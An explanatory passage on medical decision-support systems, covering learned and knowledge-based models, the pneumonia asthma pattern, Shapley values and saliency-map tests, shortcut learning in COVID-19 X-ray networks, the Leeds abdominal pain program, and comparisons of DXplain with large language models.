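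Clinical experts chose 46 of the database's more than 250 items as inputs, including age, breathing rate, blood tests, X-ray findings and a history of asthma. For each measurement, the database held the most abnormal value from the first 48 hours in hospital, but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone doesn't have 48 hours of results. *Early Machine Learning-Based Identification of Hospitalized Patients at Low Risk* (Gyimah, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer pneumonia model that uses only the first six hours. The older database also recorded both normal and missing results as zero, so no model could distinguish them.

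The label was death in hospital within 60 days, so a patient who went home and died the next day counted as a survivor. Cooper and colleagues used 9,847 patients for fitting and set aside the other 4,352 for testing.

An invented model with three inputs shows what fitting does:

log-odds of death = −5 + 0.04 × age + 1.2 (if breathing is fast) − 0.5 (if the patient has asthma)

The odds of death are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The program converts the log-odds back to a probability by computing 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds)). For a 70-year-old patient who is breathing fast, the log-odds are −5 + 2.8 + 1.2 = −1.0, which gives a 27% risk of death. If the same patient has asthma, the log-odds are −1.5 and the risk is 18%.

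People chose the inputs and the form of this equation, called logistic regression, and the computer finds the four numbers. It tries a set of weights, calculates how probable they make the outcomes in the training records, and adjusts them until it can't raise that probability any further. Suppose the records include ten fast-breathing 70-year-olds with asthma, two of whom died. With an asthma weight of zero, each has a predicted risk of 27%, and the probability of these outcomes is 0.27² × 0.73⁸, or 0.0059. With a weight of −0.5, the predicted risk is 18%, and the probability is 0.18² × 0.82⁸, or 0.0066. The computer therefore chooses −0.5 over zero, regardless of why fewer of these patients died.

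Someone must also set the threshold. The clinicians on the pneumonia project wanted no more than about 1% of the patients labelled "low risk" to die. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, tried to meet this with a program that learns IF-THEN rules from records, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". They told the program how much worse it was to call a patient who died "low risk" than to call a survivor "high risk", and the results on the test patients changed greatly:

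| Relative cost of a missed death | Share called low risk | Deaths among those | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 9.8% | 89.9% |
| 10 | 67.2% | 3.0% | 73.6% |
| 30 | 34.9% | 1.0% | 44.6% |

The only version here that met the clinicians' requirement misclassified more than half of all patients. Nearly all of those patients were survivors whom it labelled "high risk", and such errors fill hospital beds unnecessarily rather than cause deaths. A developer who only maximised accuracy would have chosen the version in the first row, which is useless for deciding who can go home.

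Finally, programmers connect the model to the live record. They face the same problems with codes, units and time limits as with a written rule, and the live data must also resemble the training data. For the pneumonia database, trained staff had read each patient's chart and coded the findings. An installed program would have to rely on whatever emergency department staff had typed in, and a blank under "asthma" might mean only that nobody had asked.

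### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

One rule the computer learned from pneumonia records was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain that doctors thought these patients were in so much danger that they often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk.

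The rule was correct as a prediction about patients who receive the usual care. The patients in the test set had also received that care, so including the rule would have improved a model's test score. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana notes that a model with this pattern suits a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The pattern also violates the assumption Cooper and colleagues had to make, that low risk in hospital means low risk at home.

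The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule. The logistic regression model had the same fault, visible as a negative weight on asthma, and they could correct it by setting that weight to zero or a positive number. The most accurate model was a neural network. Its AUROC on one set of pneumonia data was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and it was ahead by about 0.02 on the data described above. The researchers assumed that it had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have fixed that, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they didn't know what else it had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also get extra care and so look safe to send home. The researchers decided against using the neural network on patients and chose logistic regression.

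Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible readable model to the same data. A *generalised additive model* replaces each weight with a curve, so that age, for example, can add little risk up to 50 and a lot after 70. The model adds up the scores from all the curves, and theirs also included ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also assigned lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana adds heart disease and says the old neural network had probably learned these patterns as well. The rule-learning program hadn't produced any rules about them, so a readable model can miss things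 that another model has learned from the same records.

*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the pneumonia data, asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, chronic lung disease with 18% lower odds, and a history of chest pain with more than 30% lower odds. The researchers also looked for similar patterns in newer intensive care records, which list the treatments patients received. Risk rose with creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, but fell at very high levels, where doctors used continuous dialysis more often. This is good evidence that treatment can make a dangerous condition look safe, though it doesn't directly confirm the explanation for asthma.

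Repairing the model takes medical judgement, because nobody can tell from the records how many asthmatic patients would have died if treated at home. Someone has to choose the new weight for asthma, which makes the repaired model partly knowledge-based. Deleting asthma from the inputs and refitting might not be enough, since wheezing and chronic lung disease are also inputs and the model could learn some of the same pattern from them.

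Reading the curves also exposed oddities in the data. The heart rate curve had a strange shape because the database had stored every normal rate, from 40 to 120, as zero. As a result, 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero.

This kind of checking has limits. A doctor can see that asthma shouldn't lower the risk of death, but few could say whether a year of age should add 0.04 or 0.05 to the log-odds. Large models are harder to check in full. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission with 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, and in the paper they discussed only the top six terms for each of three patients.

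### Neural networks for images and signals

The pneumonia network was tiny by current standards. It had 63 inputs, because some of the 46 items were entered twice in different forms, and eight intermediate units. Each unit multiplied every input by its own weight, added up the results and applied a curved function to the total. A final unit combined the eight results into a risk estimate. Of the roughly 600 weights in the network, eight were for asthma, one for each intermediate unit, and their combined effect depended on the patient's other findings. No single weight represented the effect of asthma, so nobody could correct the pattern by changing one number.

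With images, the individual inputs have no medical meaning either. The network receives an X-ray as a grid of brightness values, and the same pixel may fall on a rib in one patient and on the background in another. A *convolutional network* slides small filters over the grid that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an edge. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and the last layer turns them into a score for each disease. Networks for heart tracings and other signals can work similarly, with voltages over time in place of pixels.

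Training, rather than a human designer, sets the weights in the filters. For every weight, the computer calculates whether a slight increase would bring the output closer to the label. It then moves all the weights a little in the right direction and repeats this over many images. A reviewer can still check the choice of patients and labels, but would learn nothing about medicine from reading the weights, of which there may be millions.

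### Language models and guideline retrieval

Most LLMs that generate text learn by predicting the next token. The software splits a text into tokens, turns each into a list of numbers and passes these through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* updates each token's numbers using those of earlier tokens, so the numbers for "it" in a clinic note can include information from "the swelling" two sentences before. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. After "aspirin and warfarin together increase the risk of", a well-trained model should give "bleeding" a high probability. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

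Sha, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for medical large language models*, list a version of the 2024 model Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. Developers usually make a medical model by further training a general one on medical text or on example questions and answers. Sha and colleagues point out that the training rewards probable text, which isn't necessarily true or logically valid.

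Retrieval, which Vollmer and colleagues used with the German cancer guideline, adds passages from a source to the prompt. To find relevant passages, the software commonly converts each passage and the doctor's question into lists of numbers, with similar meanings getting similar lists, and picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so a hospital can update the system by replacing the guideline.

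A reviewer can check whether the right passages went into the prompt, but this doesn't establish that the model used them correctly. An LLM can also write out reasons for its answer, but it produces these one token at a time, like any other text. They aren't a record of the computation the way MYCIN's trace was.

### Shapley values

When nobody can read a model, developers often use a *post hoc explanation*, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. One popular kind uses a formula from game theory, the *Shapley value*, to divide a prediction among the inputs. Shapley values for the invented pneumonia model are simple enough to calculate by hand.

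Take the 70-year-old with fast breathing and asthma, whose risk is 18.2%. Without either condition the risk would be 10.0%, so the task is to divide the rise of 8.2 percentage points between the two. The method adds the conditions one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the changes:

| Order | Effect of fast breathing | Effect of asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Fast breathing first | +16.9 | −8.7 |
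| Asthma first | +11.9 | −3.7 |
| Average | +14.4 | −6.2 |

The averages add up to the full 8.2 points, which is one of the method's attractions. The pneumonia researchers would also have noticed the pattern in their neural network from the negative value for asthma, if they had looked at the right patients. But the value does not show that intensive care was the reason. The average also hides that asthma makes more than twice as much difference in one order as in the other.

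A real model with 46 inputs has about 70 trillion combinations to try, so SHAP, the usual software, estimates the values instead. It also has to substitute something for a "missing" input, because although asthma can be absent, every patient has an age. A common solution is to borrow values from other patients, which can create impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with a 90-year-old's medical history. A different substitute can give a different explanation of the same prediction.

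### Saliency maps and the tests they fail

For images, the usual post hoc explanation is a *saliency map*, which colours the parts of a picture that most affect the output. To make the simplest kind, the software runs an X-ray through the network to get a score for, say, pneumonia, then calculates how much that score would change if each pixel in turn became slightly brighter, and colours the pixels accordingly. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, uses the network's last layer of filters, each of which produces a coarse grid covering the picture. It weights each grid by that filter's influence on the score, adds up the grids and stretches the result over the X-ray.

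*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroys everything it learned. The other trains a network on images whose labels have been shuffled, so there is no real relationship between image and label to learn. In both cases, the maps should look very different from those of a properly trained network.

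The simple maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed when the weights became random. With some other methods, the numbers behind the maps changed, but a bird from the picture was still recognisable in them, so a person could easily have mistaken the map for a real explanation. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, a program with no training, produced maps that looked much like those of the methods that failed. The tests used ordinary photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothes rather than medical images.

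A map that passes these tests depends on the network, but it might still highlight the wrong places. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes a stricter test by Hooker and colleagues, who removed the pixels that a method ranked highest and then retrained the network. If the ranking were right, the network should have performed much worse. For several methods, performance fell about as much as when pixels were removed at random.

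A hospital also needs to know whether a map can reveal that a particular diagnosis is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at a second American hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings were false, so the study had many errors on which to test the maps. The Grad-CAM maps passed the random-weights test. For findings that radiologists had also marked, the brightest point of the better network's map fell in the right area in 57.5% of cases, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

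Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map's highlighting was concentrated on the chest and tested whether this distinguished true findings from false ones. At the training hospital, it did no better than guessing for one network (AUROC 0.48) and barely better for the other (0.52). The networks' own confidence scores did better, at 0.65 and 0.66, and adding the map raised the AUROC by at most about 0.01. For one network, maps concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors at the training hospital, after accounting for confidence, but with fewer errors in Hanoi. A warning system tuned at the training hospital therefore performed worse in Hanoi.

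SHAP also did poorly. On smaller samples, its AUROC for the same network was 0.45 at the training hospital and 0.56 in Hanoi. These results are limited because the measure only checks whether a map points at the chest. A map that highlights the left lung when the disease is in the right one would get a perfect score. A finer measure might do better, but it would need someone to mark where the disease is, and hospitals don't have those labels for new patients.

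Models that combine text and images also come with heatmaps, often made from their attention. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested whether these heatmaps show what the model's answer depends on. They placed a grey patch over each of 256 positions on an X-ray in turn and measured how much the answer shifted. In one set of X-rays, regions with more attention tended to affect the answer slightly less, with correlations from −0.05 to −0.17 for three versions of MedGemma, a small medical model. In a second set, the correlations were about 0.06, so attention and influence were probably almost unrelated.

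Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer 99.1% of the time without the X-ray. A heatmap for such a model is meaningless, even if it looks sensible. Heatmaps for two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed the comparison with radiologists' outlines, but they only had to beat chance. For one classifier, the heatmap's brightest point fell inside the outline 37.5% of the time.

### Hospital markings on chest X-rays

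Saliency maps have been more useful for finding out why a whole model fails. In 2020 and 2021, several groups published networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and colleagues tested this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021; described in a report by the University of Washington's Allen School, 2021). They suspected a problem with the data, because the COVID-19 images often came from one collection and the healthy ones from another, so a network could score well just by telling the collections apart.

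The team trained networks in the same way as the published ones. The networks did well on held-back images from the original collections, but their accuracy fell by half on images from other hospitals. To find out why, the team made saliency maps, used a second network to alter images until the diagnosis changed, and edited some images by hand. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. The networks relied partly on the letters that mark the left and right sides of the body. Training on images from a single region didn't solve the problem, because those networks also did worse on images from elsewhere.

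This is *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on something that is correlated with the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives other examples, such as pen marks next to suspicious moles and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. A drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so a network that relies on drains finds patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. As with asthma and intensive care, the network has learned from what doctors did. Its accuracy fell when the researchers left out images with drains.

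In the COVID-19 study, the test at other hospitals revealed a problem, and the maps and edited images then helped to identify it. Janizek said that the problems become clear only across many images, and that a handful can look fine. A doctor who sees one map beside one X-ray is much less likely to notice them. Finding out whether explanations help doctors in practice requires experiments with doctors.

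### The argument for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use *interpretable models*, which people can read directly, instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. An explanation that matched the model in every case would make the original model unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and if it is wrong for one patient in ten, a doctor can't tell which one and so can't rely on it for any of them.

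An explanation can also predict a model's output correctly while misdescribing how the model produced it. Rudin's example is a program that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Because both are correlated with race in the data, an explanation based on race could match most of the predictions, even though the program never used race. Saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin shows a picture of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are almost identical.

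A doctor often knows something that isn't in the record, such as that the patient lives alone, and can adjust for it more easily if they can see the model's inputs and weights. Typing errors are also more likely when a model has more inputs. Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms with 130 entries will contain an error. By the same arithmetic, 37% of patients would have an error among the 46 inputs of the pneumonia network, compared with 9% among the nine inputs of the smallest logistic model that Cooper and colleagues tested.

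The usual reason for accepting an unreadable model is that it is more accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for data in tables with meaningful columns, and the evidence from hospital records mostly agrees. Caruana and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Model | Readable | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
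| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Lengerich and colleagues likewise found in 2025 that additive models predicted pneumonia deaths about as well as neural networks and XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. The eight models that Cooper and colleagues compared had error rates within one percentage point of one another. The 1990s dataset is an exception, because the neural network beat logistic regression by 0.09 on it. But logistic regression is the least flexible of the readable models, and an additive model might have closed some of that gap.

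This argument is harder to make for images. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains there and that interpretability is much harder to define, but maintains that developers can build some forms of it into image networks without losing accuracy. An additive model of single pixels, though readable in principle, would be useless in practice. The difficulty is at least as great for LLMs, which came into wide use after the article.

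DeGrave and Janizek's work supports the alternative of keeping the unreadable model and auditing it thoroughly before use. Their audit found the shortcuts, and no readable model was available for comparison. But the audit required tests at other hospitals and several explanation methods, and it could reveal only shortcuts that left a visible trace. For patient records in tables, Rudin's advice seems right as a default, because a readable model is nearly as accurate and can expose patterns like the one for asthma. For images and free text, developers mostly have to rely on testing.

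### Inside medical models

Some researchers are trying to interpret the internal activity of large networks directly, using tools such as the *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that learns to represent the activity in one layer as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can name. Unlike a saliency map, a sparse autoencoder can also suggest which part of a network to change.

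In a companion to their heatmap study, Sadanandan and Behzadan used this method on MedGemma, which sometimes changed its answer when they reworded a question about an X-ray. They traced the consistency of its answers to a feature in the 17th layer, then retrained only layers 15 to 19, which made it change its answers less often. Retraining all 34 layers more heavily reduced the changes further.

The retrained models weren't necessarily using the X-rays any better. After the heavier retraining, up to 77.9% of answers were the same without the image, and attention still didn't match the regions that affected the answer. A model can be very consistent without using the X-ray, as LLaVA-RAD was. The researchers found this by removing the image and by covering parts of it, and neither test requires looking inside the model.

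## Direct comparisons of the two kinds, and why the field moved to learning

Researchers can compare a knowledge-based system with a learned one, without examining how either works, by running both on the same patients and counting the correct answers. Few studies isolate the effect of the kind of system, because the two systems usually differ in other ways, such as the findings they use or the diseases they cover. One of the best-controlled comparisons comes from Leeds in 1972, where researchers supplied the same diagnostic program first with counts from real patients and then with doctors' estimates.

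### The Leeds abdominal pain program

Sudden abdominal pain can come from appendicitis, which usually needs an operation, or from a cause that doctors never identify. A team at the General Infirmary in Leeds, led by Tim de Dombal, built a program to choose among seven explanations. Six were diseases, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis, and the seventh was "non-specific abdominal pain", for patients in whom doctors found no cause that needed surgery. The program used Bayes' rule in the same way as Warner and colleagues' heart-disease program. It was a learned system because it took its frequencies from the records of 600 real patients.

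According to Hasman's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* (1999), the researchers first checked whether clinicians interpreted each question about the patient the same way. They dropped the questions that failed this check and defined the rest precisely. Clinicians then recorded their findings on a standard form, and a research assistant typed them in.

From January to November 1971, the team tested the program on 304 emergency patients. A registrar, a mid-ranking surgeon, examined each patient, and the program used the registrar's findings. The researchers kept the program's diagnosis from the surgeons treating the patient, then compared the program's and the clinicians' diagnoses with the final one, which usually came from an operation. The program was right about 279 patients (91.8%), and the most senior clinician to see each patient was right about 242 (79.6%). Registrars were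 right about 77.0% of patients. House surgeons, the most junior, were right about 72.2% of the 266 patients they diagnosed.

The test put the program at a fair disadvantage. Senior clinicians often saw a patient hours after the registrar, when the signs had become clearer. The program's counted failures also included ten patients it could not have diagnosed correctly, eight because their conditions were outside its list and two because the clinicians couldn't agree on the findings. Without those ten, its accuracy was 94.9%.

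The program's biggest advantage was in separating appendicitis from non-specific pain. It recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, while the senior clinicians recognised 75. It also wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six patients with non-specific pain, compared with 27 for the senior clinicians. If surgeons had followed the program in every case, they would have operated unnecessarily on six patients instead of about twenty.

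Still, 149 of the 304 patients had non-specific pain, so a program that gave that answer every time would have scored 49%. The tested program also needed a surgeon to examine the patient and fill in the form. The study compared a learned system with doctors, so it doesn't show how a knowledge-based system would have done.

### Counted frequencies and estimated ones

Leaper and colleagues, from the same group, answered that question later in 1972 with 472 patients. They ran the program once with the frequencies from the 600 cases and once with clinicians' estimates of those frequencies. Rogers, Ryack and Moeller (1979) report in *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis* that accuracy was 91.1% with the real frequencies and 82.2% with the estimates. Using the estimates doubled the error rate from 8.9% to 17.8%, or about 42 more wrong diagnoses.

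When it used the estimates, the program was a knowledge-based system like DXplain, whose numbers also came from people. Both runs used the same formula, so the difference must come from the numbers put into it.

An invented example shows how a poor estimate can distort a diagnosis. Suppose a certain kind of tenderness occurs in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of those with non-specific pain. The finding then triples the odds of appendicitis. A surgeon who remembers the textbook cases might put the figures at 90% and 10%, which would multiply the odds by nine. If these were the only two possible diagnoses, in the proportions seen in Leeds, the probability of appendicitis would be 63% with the true figures and 84% with the surgeon's. The surgeon correctly takes tenderness as a sign of appendicitis but overestimates its strength, and Bayes' rule multiplies such errors together when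 it combines many findings.

This is good evidence that doctors' percentages are worse than counted ones, but weaker evidence against written knowledge in general, because a surgeon who can't say whether a sign occurs in 60% or 90% of cases may still be able to write a sensible rule about it. The 600 cases also came from the Leeds group's own collection, so the counted frequencies probably suited the test patients better than they would have patients elsewhere.

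Other studies of the time mostly agreed. Rogers and colleagues cite Birk and colleagues (1974), who got 84% with frequencies from medical records and less than 70% with physicians' estimates. But they also cite Gustafson and colleagues (1971), who found that estimates did as well as recorded frequencies and took less time and money to collect.

The choice of formula seemed to matter less. Rogers and colleagues reviewed 58 tested systems, 60% of which used Bayes' rule, and found that different methods usually performed about equally well on the same data. In two of the comparisons they cite, the gaps were one and four percentage points. In the largest comparison, from 1972, Croft ran ten statistical methods on one dataset and found a spread of 13 points. Croft called this insignificant compared with the effect of other factors, though it is larger than the gap Leaper and colleagues found.

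A later comparison, *The Relative Accuracy of a Variety of Medical Diagnostic Programs*, included knowledge-based programs built in their own right. This 1990s study, which its journal put online in 2018, used the records of 1,270 women with abdominal pain that might have had a gynaecological cause. It tested methods ranging from purely statistical to knowledge-based. Neither expert knowledge nor more elaborate statistics improved accuracy significantly over treating findings as independent within each disease, as the Leeds kind of program does, even though experts know which findings go together. The study concluded that there was "little point in pursuing knowledge-based approaches" as far as accuracy was concerned.

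The study recommended *nearest neighbours*, which looks up the past patients most similar to the new one and uses their diagnoses. This method was at least as accurate as Bayes' rule, and the study described it as more accountable. A doctor who doubts the answer can look at the earlier patients it came from, which may be as easy to follow as a rule.

### Why the accuracy figures can't be compared

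Programs of this type did much worse elsewhere. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989), Graham Sutton tested a Bayesian program for abdominal pain and an amended version of it on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The unamended program was right in 48 to 59% of cases, depending on the hospital, the amended version in 56 to 62%, and clinicians in 65%. Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

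On a later abdominal pain database, several learning methods reached only 43 to 48% accuracy. These figures are not directly comparable with the 91.8% in Leeds, because the methods had to choose among 15 diagnoses instead of seven. A longer list gives a program more ways to be wrong, especially if it divides one broad category into several similar ones. The mix of patients also affects accuracy. Always answering "non-specific pain" in Leeds would have scored slightly higher than any of these methods did on the later database.

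Accuracy scores can be usefully compared only within one study. Senior surgeons in Leeds were right about 80% of the time and the Scottish clinicians 65%. Some of that gap may be skill, but much of it probably comes from different patients, lists of diagnoses and ways of settling the final diagnosis. The Leeds team, for example, left out a patient whose diagnosis remained in doubt even after an operation. Within each study, the program was more accurate than the doctors in Leeds but less accurate than those in Scotland.

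Hasman gives two reasons why a program like this loses accuracy when it moves to another hospital. Hospitals receive different patients, depending on whom local doctors refer, and this changes how common each disease is. Clinicians in different places also use the same words differently, so "guarding" or "severe pain" on the form may not mean what it meant in the original 600 cases. Hasman maintains that the Leeds program could work well elsewhere, but only after clinicians had trained in its terms. Attempts to extend it to indigestion and gynaecological disorders failed.

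Rogers and colleagues had already seen the same problem across the field. The accuracy of programs using Bayes' rule ranged from 57% for telling apart four chronic lung conditions to 100% for diagnosing gastric ulcers. They thought accuracy varied mainly because of the number and type of diseases.

### Weights of evidence

By the 1980s, expert systems could display the reasons for their advice, a feature that doctors liked and most statistical programs lacked. In *Statistical and Knowledge-Based Approaches to Clinical Decision-Support Systems* (1984), Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones worked on combining the two approaches, using a program for indigestion as their example.

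Their method gives each finding a *weight of evidence*, which is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Findings that support the disease get positive weights and findings against it get negative ones. Because they are logarithms, the program can add them up instead of multiplying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of a clinic's patients have an ulcer:

| Evidence about an ulcer | Likelihood ratio | Weight |
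|---|---|---|
| Starting odds (20%, or 1 to 4) | | −1.39 |
| Pain at night | 3 | +1.10 |
| Food relieves the pain | 2 | +0.69 |
| Age under 30 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Total | | −0.29 |

A total of −0.29 converts back to a probability of 43%. A doctor can read the table as a list of points for and against an ulcer and see which one mattered most.

Simple addition would still count overlapping findings twice, as MYCIN could with clubbed fingers and blue skin. The method corrects for this with logistic regression on past patients, which shrinks the weights of findings that tend to occur together. People choose the findings and describe them in medical terms, and the data determine how much each one counts. This avoids the guesswork that lowered the Leeds program's accuracy by nine points, and it keeps a readable account of the advice. The additive models for pneumonia work in much the same way, but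 with more flexible curves.

### DXplain and the language models

A program for a single complaint can rely on a few hundred cases, but one for all of internal medicine has to cover diseases that most hospitals rarely see. Until recently, every serious attempt at such a program used disease profiles written by people. In 1994, Berner and colleagues tested four of these programs, DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, on 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71% of cases, and on average fewer than half of the diagnoses that experts thought worth considering. They also suggested about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had missed. The test included no learned system because none had comparable scope.

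LLMs have that scope. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) compared DXplain with the March 2024 versions of ChatGPT 4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases from three academic medical centres. As far as the researchers could tell, the cases had never been published, so the LLMs were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Each system listed up to 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood.

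| Cases with the correct diagnosis | DXplain | ChatGPT 4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the list, with laboratory results | 26 (72%) | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) |
| Anywhere in the list, without them | 20 (56%) | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) |
| In the top five, with laboratory results | 14 (39%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |

DXplain ranked first or tied for first on almost every measure, but with only 36 cases, none of the differences was statistically significant. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that DXplain belongs to, nevertheless announced in a press release that traditional systems "outperform" generative AI, though the text of the release described DXplain only as somewhat better.

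DXplain also had more help than the LLMs, which received the case descriptions as text. Six doctors marked the findings in the descriptions, three doctors to a case, and the researchers kept the findings that at least two had marked. DXplain accepts only terms from its own vocabulary, so two members of its team, who knew the program very well but didn't know the diagnoses, translated the findings into those terms. In ordinary use, a busy doctor would have to do all of DXplain's data entry alone.

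Because people can read DXplain's knowledge base, Feldman and colleagues could work out why it failed. The knowledge base held all 36 diagnoses, but DXplain left nine of them out of its top 25. The profile of cryoglobulinaemia, a disorder of blood proteins, lacked a relevant laboratory finding, and the profile of aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, counted three weeks of chest pain too heavily against the diagnosis. An editor can correct both mistakes in a few minutes. Other failures were harder to fix. For example, when a rare disease causes only vague findings like fever and chills, DXplain ranks common illnesses above it. The researchers had no similar way to find out why an LLM had missed a diagnosis.

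The systems missed different cases. At least one of the LLMs listed the correct diagnosis in six of the nine cases that DXplain missed, so the three systems together found 33 of the 36. Some of that gain comes just from having more lists, and a doctor would have to read up to 75 suggestions to benefit from it. Even so, the result supports the researchers' plan to combine DXplain with an LLM.

Both LLMs are now well over two years old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. The closest thing to a repeat, by Rutledge, used the same 36 cases and an LLM of the same generation, ChatGPT 4. Feldman and colleagues report that Rutledge found the correct diagnosis among its first six suggestions 61% of the time. Another Mass General Brigham team published a test of newer LLMs in April 2026 but did not include DXplain. According to TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning,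 study finds*, the models gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had full information about a case, but failed to give an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. Marc Succi, who led the work, concluded in a statement from Mass General Brigham that off-the-shelf models were not ready for unsupervised clinical use.

Those two figures are compatible because they describe different stages of a diagnosis. Doctors need a list of possibilities early on, when they are deciding which tests to order, and by the time the information is complete, much of the work is over. DXplain's 72% measured how often a correct answer appeared among 25 suggestions, which is different from both, so we can't tell from the 2026 figures whether LLMs have overtaken it. They may well have, and running current models on the 36 cases would be an easy way to find out.

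### A hybrid for checking prescriptions

Developers can combine the two kinds. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks prescriptions for warfarin and other anticoagulants (blood thinners), which can fail to prevent a stroke if the dose is too low. The software alerts hospital pharmacists, who decide whether to contact the doctor.

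The written half has 44 rules about patient factors such as weight and kidney function, and 1,129 rules about drug interactions. The learned half is a boosted-tree model fitted to 75,200 prescriptions from one South Korean hospital. Its label was whether a pharmacist had intervened, which happened for 812 prescriptions (1.1%). If any rule fires, the software sets the risk to 1. Otherwise it uses the model's estimate.

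Pharmacists at three hospitals then reviewed every anticoagulant prescription over a few days:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 466 | 966 | 417 |
| Alerts | 88 | 310 | 117 |
| Alerts from rules | 67 | 199 | 108 |
| Alerts from the model | 23 | 122 | 10 |
| Prescriptions needing intervention | 12 | 82 | 22 |

The software flagged every prescription that needed intervention, both there and in a smaller test of 31 prescriptions. But there were so few errors to find that the data from hospital A are compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 74%. The software also raised many false alarms, since only 14 to 26% of its alerts at the three hospitals led to an intervention.

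The rules and the model flagged almost entirely different prescriptions. Their separate alert counts add up to 14 more than the total of 515, so they agreed on only 14, and the model did more than duplicate the rules. But the results are for the combined system, so we can't tell how many of the 116 errors the rules would have caught alone, or how many of the model's extra alerts were useful. The researchers suspect that the model produced more alerts at one hospital because more laboratory results were missing there.

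The model can add alerts but can't suppress the rules' alerts, so it can't reduce the number of unnecessary interaction warnings, which made up 37 to 48% of alerts at these three hospitals and seldom led to an intervention. The AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.92 also don't show that the model ranks prescriptions well, because each equals the average of the sensitivity and specificity at that hospital, which is the AUROC of a yes-or-no alert with the same sensitivity and specificity.

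The rules needed testing on real prescriptions too. During the pilot, 13% of alerts were technically wrong, for instance because the software had fetched an old laboratory result or miscalculated the length of treatment. Jeong and colleagues revised nine rules and added six. In the later test at hospital A, every alert was technically correct.

### Why developers turned to learning

A knowledge base written by hand takes a great deal of work to build and maintain. DXplain dates from the 1980s, and its knowledge base now has more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 findings, connected by hundreds of thousands of data points. People have to revise it as medicine changes, and the errors that Feldman and colleagues found had remained through decades of maintenance. A learned system also needs updating, but developers can refit it to new records without reconsidering every link by hand.

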